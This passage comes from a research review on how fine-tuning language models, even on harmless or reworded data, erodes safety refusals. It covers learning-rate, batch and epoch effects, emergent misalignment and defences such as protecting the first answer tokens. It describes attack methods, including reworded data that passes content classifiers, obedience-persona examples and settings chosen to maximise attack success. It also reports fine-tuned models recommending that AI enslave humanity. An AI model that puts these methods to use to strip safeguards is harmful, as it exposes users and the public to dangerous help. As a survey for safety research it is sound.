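Fine-tuning on selected harmless data can also weaken safety training in models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests that it would have refused. Training on harmless requests can do the same if the model wrongly refuses them, for example because the wording sounds dangerous. In October 2026, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) tested this idea by rewording 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions so that the model became more likely to refuse them, and keeping the original harmless answers as the training targets. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples, so a provider that filters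 uploads by content would probably let them through.

The average harm scores on the same 520 requests that He used, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | Reworded Alpaca | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The reworded data did far more damage than ordinary data but much less than harmful data. Two other test sets gave the same ordering.

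A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows more directly that the model becomes more harmful when training has to overcome more refusals. Wang and colleagues wrote four versions of the same 100 instructions, which the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. They paired each version with the same answers and gave the model the same amount of training on each. The harm scores afterwards were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the score rose with every increase in the refusal rate.

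However, initial refusals alone were not enough for the attack to work well. In another test, the researchers added the same four alarming words to harmless requests, either together in one fixed place or scattered through the request. The model initially refused at similar rates, 94% and 91%. After training, the attack success rate was 5% with the words together and 69% with them scattered. Wang and colleagues argue that when the words are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore words in that position and keep its general tendency to refuse. These were also single runs, and the success rate only measures whether refusal phrases are missing, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

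The same study gives some evidence that the number of such examples matters more than their share. In datasets fixed at 1,000 examples, most of the damage appeared only when reworded examples made up over 70%. But when the researchers kept all 1,000 reworded examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, the success rate stayed at 79% or more in all but one mixture. The added data did reduce the harm score, in one case from 2.47 to 1.53.

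### How much damage random examples do

Ordinary harmless data was almost safe in the studies by Guan and Wang, but in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues found that it made models much less safe. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 random Alpaca examples and tested them with Qi's requests. A judge model rated 6.2% of Llama's answers unsafe before training and 75.4% afterwards. For Qwen, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

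Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent harmless data from making the model unsafe. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 more safety examples, which reduced its share of unsafe answers to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the Alpaca dataset, 59.6% of its answers were unsafe.

Guo and colleagues' result may differ from He's 13.0% because the two studies used different models and counted harmful answers differently. In He's own runs, random examples did twice as much damage to Llama-3-8B as to Llama-2-7B, which suggests that the choice of model matters. He and colleagues also counted only answers with the top score for harm, while Guo and colleagues counted every answer that the judge rated unsafe. The training settings cannot explain the difference, because both studies used the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and source of examples.

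The training method probably explains most of the difference between Guo's result and Wang's. Both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, but Wang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues changed all the weights in their main runs. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA, only 2.4% of Llama's answers were unsafe after 100 examples. LoRA gave less protection with more data, and 44.8% of answers were unsafe after 5,000 examples.

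With harmful data, by contrast, LoRA and full fine-tuning work about equally well for an attacker. One possible reason is that harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse, so even a small change to the weights removes refusal. Ordinary examples may weaken refusal mainly through large, poorly targeted changes, which LoRA limits.

Fine-tuning also made Guo's Llama model less capable in general. Its MMLU accuracy fell by a fifth, from 68.6% to 55.0%, after 100 examples. Hossain and colleagues excluded runs in which accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell by more than a tenth, and the same limit applied to Guo's MMLU results would have excluded this run. The learning rate may be partly responsible, since other researchers argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss from harmless data. The Qwen result is more convincing, because that model's accuracy fell only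 from 74.3% to 69.7% while its unsafe answers rose almost ninefold.

### Forgetting, resemblance and compliance

Researchers have proposed several reasons why harmless data can weaken refusal. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the old task and the user's data as the new one. The fine-tuning objective covers only the new task.

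In an experiment by Ung and colleagues, cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. This result fits this account, but most other explanations would predict it too.

In He's experiment, the same amount of training on harmless data led to a success rate of 13.0% with random examples and 71.0% with selected ones. This suggests that forgetting is not the only cause of the damage, because damage from forgetting alone should depend mainly on how much new training a model receives.

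Models also recover their safety quickly, which is hard to explain if they have lost what safety training taught them. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0% with ten safety examples, and after 5,000, with fifty. They also started the model's answers with a refusal phrase, without further training, which cut the share of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. This second result is weaker evidence, because language models generally continue an answer the way it began. Still, both results agree with Zhang, He and colleagues' finding that one example was enough for recovery after harmful training.

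Longer runs probably do cause forgetting in the ordinary sense. After training on 5,000 examples, Guo's Llama model scored 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They argue that safety training on a narrow range of examples breaks more easily when the user's fine-tuning data falls in the same range. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves, starting from pretrained Llama 2 models. They used the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random selection.

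Similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data had a modest effect. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of harmful requests if its 5,000 safety examples were similar to Alpaca, and 39.7% if they were dissimilar. The gap reached ten points for the 13B model after fine-tuning on conversation summaries (80.3% against 70.0%), but the models with similar safety data were already about six points less safe on average before fine-tuning.

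Hsiung and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, but their results include exceptions. With 1,000 safety examples, the random selection did worse than the similar one after fine-tuning on Alpaca, at 56.3% against 48.3%. In one test with harmful data, the dissimilar selection did worst. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as how it was selected. With the full set of about 7,700 examples, the 7B model's figure after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any of the smaller selections.

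Similarity to harmful data is an imperfect guide to which harmless examples damage safety training. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by how similar their weight changes were to those from harmful examples, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100. The ranking worked only after they also accounted for how far each example was from a refusal. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful examples alone, and found that training on the 100 least similar examples reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Afterwards, 52.7% of Llama's answers were unsafe, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

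The remaining explanation is that training on helpful answers makes a model more willing to comply with any request, including harmful ones. The best evidence for it is Wang's experiment with four versions of the same instructions, which differed only in how willing the model initially was to answer them. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also supports this with a measurement of Llama3-8B's internal activity. After training on harmless data, the model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its internal activity had shifted towards compliance.

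Qi and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to take on the identity of an obedient agent. Its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The test requests also addressed the model by its new identity, which may have been essential. A dataset based on this idea had almost no effect in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

Compliance explains more of the evidence than forgetting or resemblance, but it doesn't explain two results. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of the 100 instructions chosen by He's method, so there was hardly any refusal for training to overcome. Training on them still produced a harm score of 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary data. Also, nearly every harmless dataset consists of helpful answers, yet Li's cultural dataset made Llama-3 slightly safer,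 while a medical one more than tripled its unsafe answers. Increased compliance may well be how refusal fails, but nobody can yet use this to reliably predict which harmless datasets will make it fail.

### Loss of refusal and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved in disturbing ways on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers had first reported this effect in 2025 as *emergent misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended that AI enslave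 humanity.

A refusal test, which uses only harmful requests, would not necessarily detect emergent misalignment. Testing for that involves asking innocent questions and checking whether the answers are harmful. A model that has lost only its refusals will comply with dangerous requests but may still give good advice in response to innocent questions.

The two effects also seem to depend on different features of the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce the broader effect. The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that training on the same kind of insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for that code for a computer security class, so the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. But many of the datasets that weaken refusal contain nothing flawed or deceptive.

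The boundary between the two effects is still uncertain. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the broader change as an erosion of safety training, which would make it closely related to refusal loss. Betley and colleagues say they do not have a full explanation.

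## Experiments that vary the learning rate, epochs and batch size

Fine-tuning on the same examples can weaken a model's refusals a lot or very little, depending on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size. Researchers have varied these settings, mostly with harmless data, to find out how much of the weakening comes from the settings and how much from the examples.

### How far five steps move the weights

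The ten-example run by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat took five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. They used a variant of Adam, the most common *optimiser* (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the change to a single weight in one step as follows, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\Delta = -\alpha \cdot \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}}$$

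Here α is the learning rate, *m̂* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and *v̂* is a running average of their squares. At the first step both averages contain only one gradient, so the fraction is exactly 1 or −1 and the weight moves by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. At later steps the fraction stays near 1 or −1 if the gradients keep the same sign, and shrinks towards zero if their signs vary. Five steps can therefore move a weight by at most about 5 × 0.00005 = 0.00025.

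This limit is approximate. Kingma and Ba note that a weight can exceed it if its gradient has been zero at every earlier step. With their default settings, such a weight can move by about three times the learning rate, but only after a long run of zeros, so the exception hardly matters in five steps. AdamW, the variant that Qi and colleagues used, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In LoRA, the limit applies to the two small added matrices, not the original model's weights, so learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable.

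As a rule of thumb, if a unit in the network adds up *n* inputs of similar size, weights of about 1/√*n* keep its output about as large as its inputs. Most of the matrices in Llama-2-7b-Chat take 4,096 inputs, so a typical weight would be about 0.016. Trained weights vary widely around this figure, but a change of 0.00025 is less than 2% of it.

Random changes to a model's weights have to be much larger than the changes from fine-tuning to remove refusal. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a model's weights and found that refusal disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004, while general ability declined more slowly. This standard deviation is sixteen times the largest change that the five-step run could have made to any weight.

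Training can shift a unit's output more than random weight changes do, even when its own changes are smaller, because they are coordinated. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1. Random weight changes of 0.004 mostly cancel out and shift the output by about 0.004 × √4,096, or 0.26. If weight changes of 0.00025 all push the output the same way, they shift it by 0.00025 × 4,096, or 1.02. The effect is smaller in real training, because an update fitted to the training examples lines up only partly with the activity that other requests produce.

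The direction in which the weights move also matters more than the distance when the data is harmless. The epoch on Alpaca, about 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, could move each weight by up to 0.008, which is 32 times the limit for the ten-example run, but it did much less damage. The actual distances may have differed by less than these limits suggest, because gradients from varied examples often point in different directions.

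### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with two learning rates and four batch sizes. Meta's official recipe uses the lower rate and the largest batch. The harmfulness rates, up from 0.3% before training, were:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
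| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. With the higher learning rate and the smallest batch size, fine-tuning on a harmless dataset raised the harmfulness rate almost as much as fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training.

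The effect of batch size is harder to interpret. One epoch takes about 3,100 steps with a batch of 16 but about 390 with a batch of 128, so the model trained with small batches also received far more updates. An experiment that kept the number of steps constant could show whether the noisier gradients from small batches cause any harm by themselves.

Settings can also distort comparisons between training methods. Training on Alpaca gave a harmfulness rate of 25.2% with the settings recommended for LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning, but most of this gap disappears when the batch sizes match. The LoRA run used a batch size of 16, and full fine-tuning with that batch size gave 23.6%. Guo and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for both methods, found that LoRA was much safer. However, using the same learning rate doesn't make the two methods equivalent, because LoRA usually needs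 a higher one to learn the same amount.

### Why studies disagree about epochs

The number of epochs can make a large difference when the dataset is tiny. Qi and colleagues varied it for Alpaca and for their ten non-toxic examples of an obedient agent:

| Model | Training data | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ten obedience examples | – | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
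| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Ten obedience examples | – | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% | – |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% | – |

For Llama, each epoch on the ten obedience examples was again a single step, and after three steps more than half of its answers were fully harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed more slowly, possibly because OpenAI's settings were gentler. A test that stopped after three epochs would have made the data look nearly harmless to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

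With 100 openly harmful examples, by contrast, the number of epochs made little difference, probably because the attack reached its full effect early in training. On Llama, one pass through 100 examples takes ten steps, the same number as the longest run on the ten obedience examples.

On Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell slightly with more epochs. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models were overfitting, which made them worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. But in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for up to six epochs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harmful answers generally became more common as training went on.

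With a simple chat format, maths accuracy rose from 20.3% to 33.4% over the six epochs. The share of answers with the top score for harm rose from 2.75% to 11.0%, averaged over three runs. The harm test had 400 requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, topics the researchers picked because fine-tuned models often fail on them.

The training data may explain much of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks at which the model would improve. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, its win rate on a test of following instructions fell from 82.9% to about 26%. A model that gets steadily worse at following instructions may refuse less and still give fewer answers that count as fully harmful.

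The scoring method may therefore matter too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Alpaca and on Dolly for five epochs. In all four combinations, harmfulness stayed at its raised level or kept increasing after the first epoch. They used the learning rate that Qi and colleagues had used for Alpaca, but counted every answer that gave substantial help as harmful. A decline in answer quality would lower Qi and colleagues' stricter harmfulness rate sooner.

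*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds some support. Training small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for three epochs instead of one seldom changed how often they complied with harmful requests in English tests. In tests in the language of the training data, compliance sometimes fell with longer training, and the proposed explanation is again that the models lost ability.

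The learning rate could also contribute, since it was 0.0001 in the GSM8K runs, five times the rate in the Alpaca runs. The fall for Llama on Alpaca, from 16.1% to 13.0%, is only about ten answers out of 330. To settle the question, someone would have to train on both datasets with the same settings and score refusal and answer quality separately.

Lyu and colleagues found a larger effect from changing the fixed text that surrounds each request during training and testing. With the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, 11.0% of answers were fully harmful with the simple chat format and 46.4% with the format that Qi and colleagues had used for Alpaca.

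A system prompt telling the model to behave safely gave no protection when the researchers used it in both training and testing, and 18.1% of answers were fully harmful. When they trained without the prompt and added it only for testing, 1.1% of answers were fully harmful, and the model kept most of its improvement in maths. They recommend this as a general practice, though they say they don't fully understand why it works.

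### Can better settings prevent the damage?

Kim and colleagues make the strongest claim about how much these settings matter. They argue that most of the safety loss from harmless data comes from poor optimisation, not from an unavoidable conflict between safety and usefulness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with various learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs. They also varied *gradient accumulation*, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch.

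For each model, the researchers measured the share of 520 harmful requests that it answered without a stock refusal phrase, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions. Smaller learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced unsafe answers. The researchers trained for more epochs to make up for slower learning, and found settings that kept the MT-Bench score about the same or improved it. At a low learning rate, extra epochs reduced unsafe answers from 15.6% to 8.6%. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe answers was high early on and stayed high.

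The best settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced unsafe answers after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%, or from about 83 of the 520 requests to 24. Kim and colleagues then tried a second remedy, averaging the weights over the course of training:

| Training data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly: unsafe answers | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Dolly: MT-Bench score | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
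| Alpaca: unsafe answers | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Alpaca: MT-Bench score | 4.98 | 4.67 | 5.38 |

The averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which starts at the original model and follows the training:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

θ*ₜ* stands for the trained weights after step *t*, and θ̄*ₜ* for the averaged copy. The number η sets how slowly the copy follows. The idea is that the average keeps the model closer to its original, safe weights.

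The published equation doesn't explain the result well. The best trade-off came with η = 0.25, so the latest weights make up three quarters of each new average. The original model's share shrinks by a factor of four at every step and is below one in a million after ten steps, so the average should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned model. Either the software did something different from the equation or another part of the set-up made the models safer. Kim and colleagues also made a fine-tuned model safer by mixing its weights directly with those of the original. That result is easier to understand, because mixing moves the weights back towards their starting point.

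There is good evidence that the settings matter, and it agrees with the Alpaca results from Qi and colleagues. The evidence that they account for most of the damage is weaker, partly because Kim and colleagues started with an unusually small batch. They describe their default settings as those of Qi and colleagues, but they used a batch size of 16 (eight examples on each of two processors), while Qi and colleagues used 128 for Alpaca. Some of the improvement therefore comes from correcting the batch size.

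The test was also easy, so a model can score below 5% on it despite a substantial loss of refusal. Qi and colleagues had given the same 520 requests to their Alpaca-trained Llama, and only 5.2% of the answers lacked a refusal phrase. That is lower than the 8.1% that Kim and colleagues reached with their best settings on Alpaca. But the same Llama gave fully harmful answers to 16.1% of Qi and colleagues' own 330 requests. One model fine-tuned by Lyu and colleagues scored 0.3% on the 520 requests and 11.0% on their own set of 400.

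Better settings also helped less against prompts designed to get around refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 57.5% of these prompts after default training on Dolly, 48.9% with the best settings and 37.3% with averaging. Kim and colleagues give no figure for the original model in this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe answers were due to fine-tuning.

### When the data matters more than the settings

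In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, the choice of dataset mattered more than any setting. Models trained on 15,000 examples from Orca, another collection of instructions and answers, gave unsafe answers to 0% of requests, and those trained on 50,000 did so for 0.2%. The corresponding figures were 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. This suggests that default settings alone were not enough to cause the damage.

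*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) more directly challenges the idea that good settings solve the problem. The researchers wanted to make three smaller open models safer. They collected about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, had OpenAI's o1-mini answer them, and used LoRA to train the models on its mostly safe answers. In the main runs, all three models gave unsafe answers more often after training.

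The researchers tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and none made the models safer overall. Training for one to five epochs led to similar increases in unsafe answers or, in some cases, to more answers that made no sense. Full fine-tuning did not help either. Gemma-2-2B, the model with the largest loss, gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 21.6% after LoRA and 5.0% before fine-tuning.

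Changing the data worked better. About a third of o1-mini's answers were safe but discussed the dangerous topic at length, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that these were doing the damage. They trained the models again on only the short, plain refusals. The shares of unsafe answers to 3,150 test prompts were:

| Model | Before training | All answers | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
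| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The smaller dataset also meant about 43% fewer training steps at the same number of epochs. Less training might explain why Gemma lost less of its safety, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before fine-tuning.

This study shows that a user can't count on finding good settings for every dataset, even one made up mostly of refusals. It doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, because its training prompts were harmful requests rather than ordinary instructions, and a lower learning rate may have reduced the damage without producing an overall gain.

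Fraser and colleagues separated the effect of the content from that of the training process more cleanly. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, replaced the answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, and trained that model on the new pairs with the same settings. This reduced safety far less than training on the original answers did. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before training, and slightly less safe by the end.

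A likely reason is that the gradients from a model's own answers have no consistent direction. Adam takes smaller steps when gradients point in different directions, but not when they are merely small.

### How much results vary between identical runs

Many comparisons in this field use a single training run per setting. Fraser and colleagues tested how risky that is by repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. They saved every model after each of five epochs and tested the resulting 150 versions on 440 harmful requests.

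In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 requests between runs with the same data and settings. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, but the size of the increase was unreliable.

Some of the variation came from the testing. Users can usually set a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. At a temperature of 0.7, a fine-tuned model's scores varied more across repeated tests than the original model's. One model criticised the user for a racist request in one test and fulfilled it in another. For the Llama models, average harmfulness was also higher at 0.7 than at zero.

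These figures may not carry over to larger or better-aligned models. Fraser and colleagues describe their two models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in the paper lead to the pretrained versions, so it is unclear how much refusal training the models had. Other studies with repeated runs found less variation. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points for their three models. Even so, repeating the runs changed one of their conclusions. Llama-3-8B's small increase in unsafe answers, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant over four training runs.

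A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one setting is safer than another. The doubling that Qi and colleagues found at the higher learning rate is more convincing because it appeared at all four batch sizes.

### Who chooses the settings

A low learning rate and a large batch help people who want to keep a model's refusals when they fine-tune it. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents can use these settings with little downside, and can test several versions before releasing one.

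An attacker with the weights can instead choose the settings that make the attack work best. Qi and colleagues searched for these settings for their LoRA attack with 100 harmful examples and reached a harmfulness rate of 80.6%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also searched over settings for the attacks in TamperBench.

A hosting provider can enforce its choice of training settings, but leaving even one setting open to users may be enough for an attack. Qi and colleagues could change only the number of epochs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that number determined whether the attack with the ten obedience examples was weak or strong. Kim and colleagues found that stricter settings could stop a similar attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, reducing unsafe answers from 45.8% to zero with no change in the MT-Bench score.

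Openly harmful examples would be harder to stop this way. A provider would have to limit the change in every weight to less than 0.00025 to rule out the five-step run on Llama. A customer who trains for one epoch on a dataset the size of Alpaca, with Meta's recommended settings, may need weights to change by up to 32 times that amount.

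## Measurements inside the model

Tests of a model's answers can show that its refusals have weakened, but not which part of the model changed. To find out, researchers examine the model's weights, the probabilities it gives to each possible token, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes at every layer as it processes text. Some studies only record what changes along with refusal. Others deliberately change one part of the model and check whether refusal changes too, which gives much better evidence about causes.

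### The first few words of an answer

Most refusals begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests from the ten-example study with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these first few tokens and leaves the rest of a harmful answer about as likely as it was after pretraining. The paper calls this *shallow safety alignment*.

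They tested the idea by comparing aligned models with their pretrained versions at each token position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the answer before position *k*. The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *p* is the aligned model's probability, and *q* is the pretrained model's. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If the aligned model gives a refusing word a 99% chance and a compliant word 1%, while the pretrained model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.54.

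To measure this, the researchers had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

This comparison shows only a correlation, but the researchers also changed the opening words directly. When they made the pretrained Llama-2-7B start its answers with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. When they made the aligned model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

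Safety training can therefore produce good test scores just by making a refusal phrase likely, and Qi, Panda and colleagues give two reasons why it might do only that. People who write training examples don't write answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the reward model rarely penalises one.

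### What harmful fine-tuning changes first

The same team then followed Llama-2-7B-Chat through training on 100 harmful pairs of requests and answers, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002. Each pass through the data took two gradient steps:

| Gradient steps | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

At the start of training, the first few tokens of the harmful answers had by far the highest penalties and the largest gradients. The researchers also had the model in training generate answers, and measured the KL divergence between it and the original aligned model on those answers. After a few steps, the divergence was also largest at the first few tokens.

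The size of the gradients follows from the training objective. The penalty for a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to the token's raw score is *p* − 1. Training therefore raises the score of a compliant opening word that has a probability of 0.001 with a gradient of size 0.999, compared with only 0.1 for a later word that has a probability of 0.9. The Adam optimiser largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, but the opening tokens still have the most influence on its direction.

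Harmless data produced a similar pattern. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the same model on SQL Create Context, a set of questions paired with database queries, and on SAMSum, a set of conversation summaries. The aligned model gave high probability to a friendly stock opening, but the training answers began without one, so the first tokens again had the largest gradients. After ten steps, the harmfulness rate was 13.6% for SQL Create Context and 22.1% for SAMSum. After the full runs of more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%.

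The researchers hypothesize that these large early updates affect refusal phrases as well as friendly openings. This would explain why harmless data can do damage long before a model has had time to forget much.

### Protecting the first five tokens

If the damage comes from changes to the opening tokens, then preventing those changes should preserve refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a new training objective:

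$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log r_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio *rₜ* compares the training token's probability in the model being fine-tuned with its probability in the original aligned model. The sigmoid function σ, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant βₜ sets how strongly position *t* is protected.

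The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Each token's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight, which simplifies to:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, its weight with β = 2 is 2/101, or about 0.02, so further training barely raises its probability. With β = 0.1 the weight is 0.89, and the model keeps learning the token almost as usual.

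The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Training data | Harmfulness rate, ordinary training | Harmfulness rate, protected training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 examples of an obedient agent | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% |

Results for a Gemma model were similar on the two attacks. Llama lost little performance on most tasks, though its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems after training was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

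Variations on the experiment show that the opening tokens matter. When protection was weak on every token (β = 0.1), the harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate to 86.2%. Strong protection on every token (β = 2) kept the rate to 0.5%, but the model learned less from useful data. After training on SAMSum, it scored 42.5% on summaries, compared with 51.7% after ordinary training, and training on GSM8K cut its maths accuracy from 25.5% to 2.1%.

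The objective gives no protection on the first training step. *rₜ* is then 1, so the weight is also 1 whatever the value of β, and the step is the same as in ordinary training. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called *warm-up*. Without it, protected training still ended with a harmfulness rate of 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on the obedience examples.

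On harmless data, warm-up alone accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Ordinary training with warm-up gave rates of 3.8% on SAMSum and 3.3% on SQL Create Context, almost as low as with the new objective. Protected training without warm-up did not lower the rate on SAMSum, which was 23.1%. This supports the view that much of the damage from harmless data comes from poor training settings, at least for these two datasets. With the harmful examples, warm-up alone had no effect, and the rate stayed at 89.4%.

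This objective can protect only hosted fine-tuning, where the provider runs the training. It barely protects tokens after the fifth, and Qi, Panda and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may adapt to it.

They also tried to make the alignment deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mix of ordinary data and 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When they forced this model to start its answer with five harmful tokens, it gave a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time. Ordinary training on SAMSum now raised its harmfulness rate to just 2.1%, but training on the 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. So shallow alignment can't be the whole reason harmful fine-tuning works.

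### Small parts of the model that control refusal

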